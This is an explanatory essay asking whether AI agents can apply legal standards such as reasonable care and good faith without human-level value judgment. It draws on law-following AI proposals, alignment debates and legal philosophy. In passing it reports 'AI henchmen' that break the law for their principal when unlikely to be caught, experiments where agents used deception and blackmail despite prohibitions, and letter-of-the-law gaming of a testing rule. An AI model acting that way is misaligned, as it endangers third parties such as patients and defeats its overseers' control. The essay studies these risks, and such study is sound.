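# Do AI systems need human-level value judgment to follow legal standards such as reasonableness and good faith?

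## The question and the legal and alignment terms it uses

Lawmakers write legal norms in two main forms. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes its conditions in advance, while a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care" or "deal in good faith", leaves someone to judge what it requires in each case. AI systems now carry out tasks as well as produce text, and some lawyers and AI researchers want to design them to obey the law, which standards make harder. A system may be able to apply standards correctly only if it understands what people value, in which case making AI lawful is no easier than giving it good values in general. Alternatively, court decisions and other legal materials may supply enough of the content to make lawfulness the easier goal.

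An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code. Suppose a contractor uses one to maintain a hospital's servers, and a software vendor releases an update that closes a security hole. The agent can install the update immediately or test it first on a spare machine. Each hour of testing makes a crash less likely but leaves the hole open an hour longer. Neither statute nor the contract sets a testing time, so the only legal requirement on the point is to take reasonable care.

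Strictly speaking, the duty is the contractor's. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI systems do not currently count as legal actors with duties of their own. One approach they describe is to design the agent to follow the law that would bind a human doing the same job. The agent would then have to decide, as the technician does, how long is long enough.

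### Rules, standards and who decides

A legislature could have answered with a rule that every update must be tested for 48 hours on a separate machine. The agent could follow that rule by doing little more than tracking the time. But 48 hours is far too long for an update when attackers are already using the flaw it fixes, and may be too short for one that rewrites a patient database. A standard avoids both mistakes but doesn't tell the agent how long to test.

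Reasonable care, also called due care, is the care a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, and falling short of it is negligence. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, use the example of a spill on a grocery store's floor. No law sets a fixed time for mopping it up, such as three minutes, but if a customer slips, the store must pay for the injury if it took longer than it reasonably should have. Patel and colleagues argue that the reasonable time depends not only on how long most stores take but also on how long they ought to take, which is a normative judgment. Likewise, in the server example, a court could find an hour of testing careless even if a survey showed that most technicians test for an hour.

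Rules need some judgment too. A 48-hour rule for "software updates" works well in familiar cases but is harder to apply when somebody changes a configuration file. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* describes such a change at the web traffic company Cloudflare in November 2025. The change seemed minor, but the file grew larger than expected, spread across the network and caused crashes. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly settle whether that change was a software update. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this problem open texture, meaning that people know how to use a general word in familiar cases but its use is unsettled in some new ones. "Reasonable" also has open texture, and the word alone settles far fewer cases than "48 hours" does.

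O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Law-Following AI* that enforcement of the duty to take reasonable care comes almost entirely after a failure has injured someone. Courts usually decide what the duty required only at that point. In an American trial, the jury normally decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the judge decides whether the evidence could support such a finding. Without a jury, the judge does both. An AI agent has to choose before a court rules on its choice, and that ruling may come years later or never.

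A dispute over a software update shows how slow this can be. In July 2024, a defective update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta sued, alleging that the update went out "without minimal testing" and without staged deployment, which means releasing an update to a few machines before the rest, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Jonathan Stempel reported for Reuters that in May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta try to prove gross negligence, citing its allegation that a test on a single computer would have caught the error. Gross negligence is more serious than ordinary negligence, and the judge did not decide whether CrowdStrike had committed it. In January 2026, about 18 months after the outage, Computer Weekly reported that the suit was still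 in the courts.

A court's decision can become a precedent. Broadly, later courts must follow a precedent if it comes from a higher court in the same legal system, and otherwise they may only have to weigh it. Suppose an appeal court holds that sending an untested update to every machine at once is negligent. This settles the question for an agent about to do the same thing, but not for one that has tested the update on one machine for twenty minutes while an attack is under way, because the court never had to decide how much testing is enough. Coverage is the share of new fact situations whose outcome existing precedents settle.

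### Reasonableness elsewhere, good faith and unconscionability

Reasonable care is the best-known standard of reasonableness, but Patel and colleagues find others in virtually every area of law. These standards don't all depend on ordinary opinion to the same degree. Antitrust law forbids "unreasonable" restraints of trade, for example, but they note that this test isn't meant to track closely what ordinary citizens think of anticompetitive conduct. A good sense of everyday opinion would therefore help an agent more in the spilled milk example than in judging a merger.

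Contract law adds two standards that apply as soon as an AI agent buys or sells on someone's behalf. One is good faith, a duty to deal honestly and fairly with the other party to a contract. Suppose a woman agrees to buy a house on condition that a bank will lend her the money. She then finds a house she prefers, never applies for the loan, and says the condition has failed. She has followed the contract's wording, but a court may well still hold that she broke the contract.

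Unconscionability is the ground on which a court refuses to enforce a grossly unfair contract or term. For example, a gym might sign up members on a form they cannot negotiate, with small print that lets it keep charging for five years after a member cancels. A court could strike out that term even though the member signed the form. The text of the law sets no numerical threshold, so somebody has to judge how unfair a contract or term must be before a court refuses to enforce it.

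### Intent-alignment, value-alignment and law-following AI

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act within constraints that people choose. Researchers distinguish several alignment targets, and one example shows how they differ. Suppose the contractor tells the agent, "Install the update now and skip the tests, since nobody will trace a crash back to us."

- An agent has intent-alignment if it reliably does what the person it works for (its principal) intends. This agent installs the update.
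- An agent has value-alignment if it also keeps to moral constraints which that person cannot override. This agent refuses if the danger to patients makes the order wrong.
- A law-following AI is one designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, even when its user would prefer otherwise. This agent refuses if skipping the tests would be negligent.

These definitions follow O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. They treat law-following as an alternative to value-alignment and a complement to intent-alignment. A law-following agent still serves its principal, within the limits of the law. General alignment is the wider goal of getting an agent both to serve its principal's intentions and to respect moral constraints.

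In their 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury. Their proposal does not require perfect obedience to every statute. They think the case for it is strongest where agents do the work of government officials. Basic tort law includes the duty of reasonable care, so even this modest list contains a legal standard.

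### Grasping a standard and acting on it

An agent that mishandles the update might be lacking either of two things.

An agent might lack a descriptive grasp of values, which is the ability to tell what people or courts would judge right, whether or not the agent is moved by it. A swindler can have an excellent descriptive grasp of fairness, because swindling depends on knowing what will seem fair to customers. Or the agent might lack the disposition, which here means the tendency to act on its grasp of values or law.

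An agent can know what the law requires without being motivated to obey it, or be motivated to obey but misjudge what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues call the first kind "AI henchmen" when they are loyal agents that treat the law purely as a means and break it when that serves their principal. A henchman in charge of servers could accurately estimate that a jury would condemn installing an update without testing it, and that no one would ever find out, and then install it. The second kind of agent always refuses to do what it considers negligent, but it might consider five minutes of testing ample for a database that a whole hospital relies on. Better legal information would help this agent but make the henchman more dangerous. Definitions of law-following AI therefore refer to motive as well as knowledge. An early definition, in *Law-Following AI 1* (O'Keefe 2022), includes a motivation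 to obey the law that does not depend on whether the system's principal wants it to.

Evidence that a model grasps a legal standard is therefore not evidence that it is disposed to follow it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and by the spring of 2025 the company's o3 model had earned several A+ grades, according to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues. These grades show real progress in applying law on paper, but they don't show how the same model would act with access to a server, an impatient principal and no one checking its work. Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that earlier evaluations of legal reasoning mainly measure what models are able to do, and that researchers need separate tests of what models have a propensity to do.

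An agent that breaks a rule has also not shown that it failed to understand the rule. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, cites experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which agents resorted to deception and blackmail, often despite explicit prohibitions in their instructions. Hernandez Delgado concludes that the main difficulty is getting an agent to act reliably on any constraint, whether it comes from law or from values. If so, that difficulty affects both law-following and general alignment, and a comparison between the two has to focus on what each requires an agent to understand.

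### The two claims

Participants in this debate agree that AI systems need some grasp of values to follow the law, but disagree about how much. O'Keefe and colleagues, who favour law-following AI, accept that such systems will at least need descriptive ethical reasoning to understand the content of the law.

The same-problem claim is that applying legal standards correctly requires the same understanding of human values as general alignment. If so, an agent that can judge reasonable care across the whole range of cases already understands human values well enough for general alignment, and aligning it to law instead of values would not reduce the work of teaching it to understand them. Hernandez Delgado defends a version of this claim, arguing that following the spirit of the law "collapses back into value alignment".

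The narrower-problem claim is that precedent and legal institutions specify standards well enough to make law-following easier than general alignment. O'Keefe and colleagues lean toward this view, arguing that law has agreed sources, relatively clear wording and procedures for settling disputes, while ethics has no such procedures. Kolt and colleagues are more guarded and say that precedent and methods of interpretation offer "partial solutions". Precedents need not settle every question for the claim to hold, because an agent can ask a lawyer or take the more cautious course when the answer is in doubt.

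One of these claims might hold for reasonable care and the other for unconscionability. Following the law could even be harder than general alignment in some areas, because an agent must also master technical law, such as the antitrust sense of "unreasonable", which it could not work out from moral understanding alone.

Both claims imply that an agent with a good library of precedents should do well on familiar facts, but they differ on cases no court has seen. Suppose the agent can copy the hospital's entire system and run the update through thousands of simulated days in a few minutes, so that testing that once took hours of a technician's time now takes almost none. An attack is spreading from hospital to hospital by the minute, and all the earlier decisions concern people who worked at human speed.

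If the same-problem claim is right, the agent must weigh a crash on the wards against the theft of patient records much as a conscientious person would, and past decisions will not settle the comparison. It should make more errors as the facts differ more from decided cases. A better understanding of what people care about should help it a good deal, and more precedents like the old ones only a little.

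If the narrower-problem claim is right, the reasons courts gave in disputes about other kinds of work also apply to this kind, and the agent can estimate how a court would apply them. The agent should make few enough errors for caution and legal advice to handle. Two agents with the same legal materials should agree with later rulings about equally often, even if one judges moral questions outside the law much better.

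To reason from precedent, an agent has to find the right earlier case. The simulated test resembles a technician's trial run in some respects and a drug trial in others, and someone has to decide which respects matter. The agent can do this without a full sense of what people value only if the ordinary methods of legal analogy are enough to make that choice. An agent would rarely face the choice with high coverage, but could face it with every update if coverage were low.

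## What lawyers and alignment researchers have argued about the difficulty of law-following

An early version of this dispute began online in February 2020. Michael St. Jules asked whether programmers could limit lawbreaking by a very capable AI, for instance by allowing only actions with less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking any law. Rohin Shah, a machine learning researcher, doubted that this was worth trying. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer by training who later led the work on *Law-Following AI*, thought it might be. Shah and O'Keefe disagreed about whether the law is easier for a machine to learn than what people want, and many later arguments resemble points one of them made.

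### The exchange between Shah and O'Keefe

Shah's first objection was that nobody can write a definition of lawbreaking in program code. Developers could instead train a system to recognize illegal conduct, but Shah argued that they might as well train it to recognize what people want it to do, which would make it far more useful.

O'Keefe replied that law is probably more definite than human values. It has authoritative texts to learn from, and courts settle disputes about what those texts mean. He guessed that many harmful actions are also illegal, and that an AI could often be more certain that such an action was illegal than that it was misaligned. For example, an agent considering whether to copy patient records to an outside server may find a privacy statute that forbids it, and then wouldn't have to work out how much privacy matters. O'Keefe accepted that legal compliance might require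 solving AI safety in general, but he thought this somewhat unlikely.

Shah agreed that human values are harder to pin down than law. But by alignment he meant something more modest, close to intent-alignment, in which the system does what its user has in mind without deceiving or manipulating the user. He asked O'Keefe to imagine a law that forbids AI systems to deceive their users and requires them to do what they believe their users want. A system that followed only this law would be aligned in Shah's sense, and following all the other laws too seemed to him much harder.

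O'Keefe answered that real laws come with huge bodies of interpretation and worked examples. He also thought the number of laws mattered less than Shah supposed, because lawyers learn general methods of interpretation that they can apply to unfamiliar statutes. He reasoned that a system able to follow one law should need only a little more to follow the rest.

Shah replied that if the system learns from all that commentary, developers are no longer programming the law into it. They are relying on its intelligence to understand the text, he said, and a system intelligent enough for that should also understand what people want. O'Keefe expected machines to master formal systems first, and he considered law more formal than everyday language. Shah agreed about pure logic problems but not about law, because reading a statute already requires a command of ordinary language. He added that GPT-2,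 OpenAI's 2019 language model, did not seem particularly literal.

O'Keefe's remaining argument was that an agent that learns from people in general has to decide whose opinion counts, whereas the legal system ranks its own pronouncements, so a supreme court's decision outweighs a trial court's. He conceded that this matters less if the agent only has to follow its principal's instructions. Shah said he would feel better about a system learning law than about one learning a single true set of human values.

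Shah and O'Keefe disagreed less than it first appeared, because they were comparing law with different things. Shah compared it with the wishes of one person, who can usually answer questions, while O'Keefe compared it with the values of everybody. Shah's argument is strong against the view that law-following is easier than intent-alignment, but much weaker as a case that law-following is as hard as value-alignment. The contractor in the hospital example can tell the agent what they want, but nobody can tell it in the same way how to weigh the contractor's interests against the patients'.

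Shah's imaginary law resembles real proposals, described by Kolt and colleagues, to give AI systems a fiduciary duty of loyalty. This duty would require the systems to act strictly in their users' best interests while avoiding wrongdoing, and to avoid wrongdoing they would have to follow much of the rest of the law.

Another reason Shah thought the effort unnecessary was that, if alignment to a principal works, society can hold the principal responsible and give the police capable AI systems of their own. O'Keefe pointed out that those police systems would have to judge whether an agent's actions were legal, so somebody would need to build the legal understanding anyway. He preferred to put it in the agent. The two jobs differ somewhat, however, because a police system examines an action after it happens, while the hospital's agent must choose before anyone knows whether the update will crash.

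### The case for law as a target

By 2025 language models could read statutes and judgments directly, and few people still imagined translating laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues now gave more weight to legitimacy. Their main example is Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Many critics concluded that the company's employees were building their own politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues think critics are right to worry when a small group of developers chooses the values an AI uses to override its users. They argue that in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, because separately elected bodies must agree on it and independent courts interpret it.

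That is a reason to have AI systems follow law, but it doesn't make law easier to follow. A tax code can have wide democratic support and still be very hard to understand. They also make two points that bear more directly on difficulty. Lawyers largely agree on which sources count, and people can judge whether a legal argument is valid more easily than whether an ethical one is correct. The second point could matter a good deal in training, where developers need to grade a model's answers. A grader can check whether an answer about negligence cites a binding decision and reports it accurately.

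O'Keefe and colleagues also say that legal rules tend to be clearer than ethical maxims. This is plainly true of a speed limit but much less true of standards, since "take reasonable care" is hardly clearer than "be considerate". Any extra clarity a standard has must come from the decisions that apply it.

The advantage of courts is that they have been ruling for centuries and publishing their reasons, not merely that they can resolve disputes. A developer could give ethics a dispute procedure too, by telling an agent not to do bad things and appointing an arbitrator to resolve any doubts, but the agent still wouldn't know what to do before the arbitrator ruled.

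O'Keefe and colleagues quote a 2024 textbook by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that law is legitimate only when its interpreters are democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. By this standard, an AI agent that decides for itself what "reasonable" means lacks legitimate authority unless people can review its decisions.

O'Keefe and colleagues don't propose law as the only constraint on AI, or say that agents should do without moral reasoning. They concede in a footnote that following the law takes some descriptive ethical reasoning. The hospital's agent, for instance, has to know that people regard a patient's death as far worse than a lost day of billing records. They don't say there how much of this knowledge legal standards require.

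### The letter and the spirit of the law

Hernandez Delgado argues that following the law takes a great deal of value judgment, and presents the problem as a dilemma. If developers train an agent to follow the letter of the law, a capable agent may find conduct that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. Hernandez Delgado connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. For example, if a rule requires every update to run for 48 hours on a separate machine, the agent could leave the update on an idle computer for two days and never open the patient database.

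If developers instead train the agent to follow the spirit of the law, it must infer the purpose behind each norm, which Hernandez Delgado says takes moral or social reasoning. That reasoning brings back the uncertainty and disagreement that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid by choosing law over values.

The first half of this dilemma mostly does not apply to standards, because "reasonable care" has so little wording to exploit, but the second half applies fully. Hernandez Delgado moves rather quickly, though, from the need for some moral reasoning to the need for value-alignment. An agent can often learn a norm's purpose from a committee report or an earlier judgment, much as it would learn any other fact about what lawmakers did. For example, it can learn that a testing rule exists to protect patients without deciding how much a society should spend on hospital software.

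The objection has more force when one norm serves purposes that conflict. The duty of care protects patients from both a crash and the theft of their records, and an agent can know both purposes without knowing which danger matters more in a particular case. If courts have weighed similar dangers before, the agent can use their decisions as a guide. Otherwise, it seems the agent must weigh the dangers itself.

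Hernandez Delgado also objects that O'Keefe and colleagues give no technical reason why developers should find it easier to align a system to law than to values. This objection seems fair, because O'Keefe and colleagues argue about how good a target law is, and they acknowledge that current training methods cannot guarantee alignment to any target.

Hernandez Delgado reports some evidence of legal competence. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight language models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of international humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time, and the best refused more than 98%. But Hernandez Delgado notes that the violations were overt and easy to recognize. A model can refuse such requests and still be unable to say whether an hour of software testing is enough.

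Hernandez Delgado also objects that legal systems conflict. Suppose the contractor is in Texas, the servers are in Ireland and the hospital is in Ontario. Kolt and colleagues list all of these places, and the home of the AI's developer, as possible sources of the law the agent should follow. Moral views also differ between places, but the legal problem is somewhat easier because courts already have principles for deciding which country's law applies. Kolt and colleagues suggest starting from those principles. Once the agent knows which country's law applies, it still has to apply that country's idea of reasonable care.

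### Law as material for teaching values

Some lawyers are more hopeful about the overlap between law and values. They argue that if legal standards contain so much of what people care about, an AI could learn human values by studying law.

Legislators cannot foresee every situation their statutes will govern, and AI developers cannot foresee every situation their systems will meet. John Nay argues in *Law Informs Code* (2023) that standards help with both problems because they let people form a shared understanding and extend it to new circumstances. Court decisions on good faith or reasonable care record how people have resolved conflicts between values, in a form a machine can learn from. In a passage that O'Keefe and colleagues quote, Nay acknowledges that law reflects the history of political power in a society, but says it is still the most democratic expression of what the governed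 value.

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, develops a similar idea. He says earlier writers mostly treated law as an umpire that penalizes an AI for bad conduct and neglected its possible use as a coach. His example is a user who asks ChatGPT to book the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana, on the day of the Indianapolis 500 motor race, when the top-rated room costs $1,000. The user may be going to the race, or may much prefer a cheaper room of the same quality in neighbouring Indianapolis.

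Boeglin divides alignment into four problems and finds legal material for each:

- Control means getting the system to take on human objectives while keeping enough freedom to pursue them. The law of authority and loyalty would keep ChatGPT from booking a room without permission.
- Orientation means knowing whom to serve. Legal principles would direct ChatGPT to the user, and away from a worse room that earned OpenAI a higher commission.
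- Divination means working out what people want from what they say and do. Default contract terms, trade customs and implied terms such as reasonableness would help ChatGPT interpret the request.
- Ethics means having moral limits. The law would rule out blackmailing the hotelier for a discount, even if the user didn't mind.

Here the agent uses reasonableness to interpret its own user's instruction, unlike in the hospital example, so practice with a legal standard would contribute directly to intent-alignment. In 2020 Shah argued that a system able to understand law could also understand people's wishes. Boeglin's proposal suggests that learning to understand law may help a system understand those wishes.

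If Nay and Boeglin are right, learning to follow legal standards overlaps heavily with learning human values, but learning human values may still be the larger task. Case reports contain a lot about broken contracts and injured customers but little about how to console a friend or when to forgive one. An agent could learn all the values that matter for negligence and still have much to learn about the rest of life. Boeglin includes law's incompleteness among the objections he expects.

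Kolt and colleagues, who include both Boeglin and O'Keefe, are more cautious. They call legal alignment a "lower bound" that should complement other approaches, and say it cannot solve every problem of AI safety and ethics. They also think legal methods could be useful where no law applies. For example, Anthropic trains its models on a written set of principles it calls a constitution, and the techniques lawyers use to interpret ambiguous statutes could help a model interpret an ambiguous principle.

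Those techniques differ in how much moral judgment they need. Some restrict the interpreter to the text and fixed conventions for reading it. Others rely on analogies to the facts of earlier cases. In a third approach, associated with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the interpreter chooses the reading that fits general principles of justice and fairness. Kolt and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that AI systems could not yet do the moral reasoning this approach requires, but expected them to improve.

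They said much the same about analogy, which also calls for complex normative judgments. This counts against the narrower-problem claim, because if comparing cases takes moral judgment, a library of precedents reduces the need for such judgment but doesn't remove it. Their remark about what systems could do is a weaker objection, because they based it on an assessment of the models of the time rather than on a test, and models have improved quickly since.

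### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Alignment researchers had meanwhile been arguing over how hard it is to give a machine human values. Matthew Barnett started one such debate with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), which examined the earlier views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They had long warned that human values are complex and that an AI might carry out a badly specified wish literally. In an essay by Yudkowsky, somebody wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building but doesn't specify that she should be unhurt. Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

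Barnett argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions and, unlike the broom, did what users meant even when they had put it badly. He thought developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. This requires more than a system that understands human values, since such a system might still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett concluded that specifying human values had proved easier than MIRI's researchers had once suggested.

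According to Barnett, the reply is that MIRI never doubted a clever AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. MIRI's 2017 research agenda compared this to evolution, in that people can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives. Barnett agreed that GPT-4's good answers do not show that it cares. But he maintained that MIRI had expected trouble with both understanding and caring, and he quoted its researchers as evidence.

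GPT-4's performance supports Shah's 2020 claim that a system able to read law would also understand a lot about what people want, and weakens O'Keefe's early guess that machines would master law first. It also makes the claim that following law and understanding human values are the same problem less discouraging. If following legal standards takes an ordinary person's grasp of values, and models already have most of that, the requirement may not be much of an obstacle.

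An ordinary person's judgment may not be good enough, though. Barnett considers the objection that a very powerful AI would need better moral judgment than that to avoid catastrophe, and rejects it because it sets a higher bar than MIRI's own essays had. Ordinary judgment is a more natural aim for legal standards, since negligence law compares conduct with that of a reasonable person, not an infallible one. But ordinary people often disagree about close cases, which are the ones that go to trial. In those cases, a model that matches the average person will give an answer that many people reject, and the agent needs a reason to prefer the model's answer to theirs. O'Keefe's point about authority is useful here, because a binding decision would supply such a reason.

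### Alignment targets that are themselves standards

Companies align their models by training them toward written documents rather than toward human values themselves, and those documents now contain standards of their own. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's own agency, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation.

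Some of the definitions would be familiar to a negligence lawyer. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant professional norms and doing work people can rely on. If the hospital's agent ignored the law and tried only to act with care in this sense, it would still have to decide how long to test the update. It would consider much the same things as a court: how bad a crash would be, how close the attackers are and what competent technicians usually do.

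OpenAI offers examples to help. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one in which a model compares job offers for someone who has previously said that predictable hours matter. The model may use that preference if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Published court judgments probably have this problem less often, because people seldom pay to litigate a case whose outcome is obvious. But OpenAI can write a new example whenever it notices a gap, while a court has to wait for someone to sue.

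Mowshowitz also welcomes the Spec's extended discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, so OpenAI faces the choice between the two that Hernandez Delgado posed for law. He notes that the updated Spec puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law when explaining the purpose of its highest-ranking instructions. A model trained toward OpenAI's values therefore needs some knowledge of law, just as a law-following agent needs some knowledge of values. Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully live up to the Spec.

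So developers who choose values over law still have to deal with vague terms. If law has an advantage over a company's own list of values, it is that law has a larger public record of how people have applied its vague terms, and courts that the company doesn't control.

### Which premises evidence can test

Evidence will not settle the whole dispute. Part of it is a question for political philosophy, namely whether law is a more legitimate guide than a company's values. The dispute also depends on what it means to understand the word "reasonable", since that partly determines whether an agent can apply the word without sharing the values behind it.

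O'Keefe's claim that law is more definite than human values is easier to test. For standards, it implies that coverage is fairly high and that judges shown the same facts should agree about negligence more often than people agree about right and wrong. Researchers can also test Hernandez Delgado's argument by checking whether models with better moral judgment come closer to the verdicts of courts and ordinary people.

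## Whether applying a value-laden term requires sharing the values

Whether an agent can apply "reasonable" without sharing the values behind it depends partly on how people apply general words to new kinds of cases. Hart took the idea of open texture from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who introduced it in 1945. Waismann argued that nobody can foresee every condition in which people will use a word such as "cat" or "gold", so no definition covers them all. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, recalls Waismann's examples of a gigantic cat and radioactive gold. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether an animal that grows to a gigantic size is still a cat, because nobody has needed to decide.

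Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already disagree about whether some things are pink, while "gold" has open texture because its use, though clear now, might become uncertain later. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann seems to think people draw boundaries only by defining words. If Ben-Yami is right, courts may be able to settle a word's use case by case without defining it.

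### Vehicles in the park

Hart brought the idea into law in a 1958 article, using the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but Hart asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. In the penumbra, the word's meaning doesn't settle the case, so the judge has to choose, and Hart thought a sensible judge would choose with some aim in mind.

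Hart denied that the aim must be morally good. Courts in Nazi Germany sentenced people for criticizing the regime, and he pointed out that such a court might choose the sentence by considering only what would keep the tyranny effective. On this account, an agent needs to know ordinary English for most cases and officials' aims for the rest.

Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, replied the same year that purpose matters in the core too. Suppose some citizens want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One man, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, has fallen asleep sitting upright. Another has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only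 the first man is asleep, but a judge who knows the rule's purpose might well fine only the second.

Hart accepted in 1983 that a rule's obvious purpose can sometimes settle what its words leave open. So applying even a descriptive word can require some knowledge of what lawmakers wanted. But an agent could learn the park rule's purpose as a fact, as it could with a testing rule.

### Why "reasonable" differs from "vehicle"

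A park keeper can recognize most vehicles without judging whether vehicles are good, but "reasonable" is already evaluative in everyday speech. Philosophers divide evaluative words into thin and thick ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, thin words such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate something while describing very little about it, whereas thick words such as "selfish" and "cruel" seem to both evaluate and describe. An act can be bad in many ways, but it is selfish only if the person doing it puts their own interests ahead of other people's.

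"Negligent" is fairly thick, because calling conduct negligent criticizes it for one kind of fault, carelessness about risk. "Reasonable" is closer to thin, because a reasonable price, a reasonable doubt and a reasonable delay have little in common except that each is acceptable by some standard.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart thought that reasonable care also has clear cases, but for a different reason. He observed that little is lost by making drivers stop and look before they cross a railway line, unless they are taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital. The ordinary case is clear because one consideration obviously outweighs another, not because all careful acts look alike. In the server example, an hour of testing could be clearly reasonable on a quiet day but clearly negligent once attackers have reached the hospital next door.

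Some philosophers have tried to derive evaluations from plain descriptions. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that if an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, then it is rude, and nobody can consistently accept the description and deny the rudeness. If "negligent" worked like this, an agent could reach a verdict from the facts alone. A common reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that by the same reasoning an overt sexual display would be lewd and therefore bad in some way, yet many people accept that a display is overtly sexual and see nothing bad in it. Applying Foot's argument to "negligent" raises a further problem, because the obvious description to start from is that someone took too great a risk with other people's safety, and "too great" is itself an evaluation.

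### Moral reasoning and detached advice

Dworkin thought judges couldn't avoid moral reasoning in hard cases, those that no settled rule decides. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which New York's highest court refused an inheritance to a young man who had murdered his grandfather to get it. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, so the court relied on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Hart believed that judges make new law when existing law doesn't settle a case. Dworkin replied that they should look for the principles that fit past decisions and give them their best moral justification.

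Dworkin also wrote that words like "reasonable" and "negligent" make a rule's application depend on principles beyond the rule, although even the loosest such word limits which principles count. Suppose past decisions on computer maintenance fit two principles equally well, one requiring operators to guard above all against the worst outcome and the other requiring them to keep total expected harm as low as possible. Dworkin's judge would ask which principle is fairer to patients and contractors, and couldn't find the answer by rereading those decisions.

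Joseph Raz gave the best reason to think that people can state what a norm requires without accepting it. He noticed that people often give advice from a point of view they don't share. Someone who eats meat can tell a vegetarian friend, "You shouldn't eat that, it has bacon in it." A Catholic expert on Jewish law can tell an observant Jewish friend what that law requires. Neither adviser accepts the norm or is predicting how anyone will behave. Raz called such advice detached, and lawyers give it whenever they explain a statute they think foolish.

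Advice about bacon is easy because the norm is definite. When a norm is a standard, the adviser may have to work out what someone who accepted it ought to conclude, and Raz believed that the law sometimes has no answer. In his view, the law on a point is whatever people can identify from sources such as statutes and judgments without moral argument. If a statute requires courts to decide what is reasonable, and no earlier decision settles the matter, the court must use moral considerations from outside the law. A detached adviser could report all this correctly and still not know how long to test the update.

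Kolt and colleagues draw on Hart, Dworkin and Raz but deliberately don't choose between their theories. For standards, though, the choice affects how developers should design an agent. When earlier decisions don't settle a case, an agent that followed Dworkin would look for the morally best reading of them. An agent that followed Raz would recognize that the law didn't settle it, and could then ask its principal or take the more cautious course.

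### McDowell's outsider

The strongest argument for the same-problem claim comes from John McDowell, who was writing about ethics, not law. In a 1981 article, he attacked the view that a value judgment can be separated into noticing some plain feature of the world and having an attitude toward it.

Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* illustrates that view with an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who imagined a tribe called the Kumi. When the Kumi see that someone has killed an outsider in the face of danger, they conclude that the act is "gopa" and then glory in it. An anthropologist could learn to use "gopa" perfectly by watching for such killings, without understanding why anyone would be proud of them.

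McDowell doubted that real value words work this way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a value word were just a plain description plus an attitude, an outsider could learn exactly which things it applies to without understanding the attitude.
2. An outsider cannot learn this without understanding the attitude.
3. So the word does not divide into a description and an attitude in this way.

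According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, learning what a value-laden term applies to seems to include applying it correctly in new cases and recognizing one's own mistakes. To apply a legal standard to facts that no court has seen, an AI system would need the same ability.

Examples make the claim about the outsider plausible. Suppose an outsider decides that "courageous" means showing strength and determination in the face of conflict. Croom imagines someone who wants to read in peace in a room of crying babies and resolutely slaps each baby to silence it. The act fits the description, but nobody would call it courageous. The outsider could add that a courageous act must not be foolish or degrading, but would then have to understand those evaluations too.

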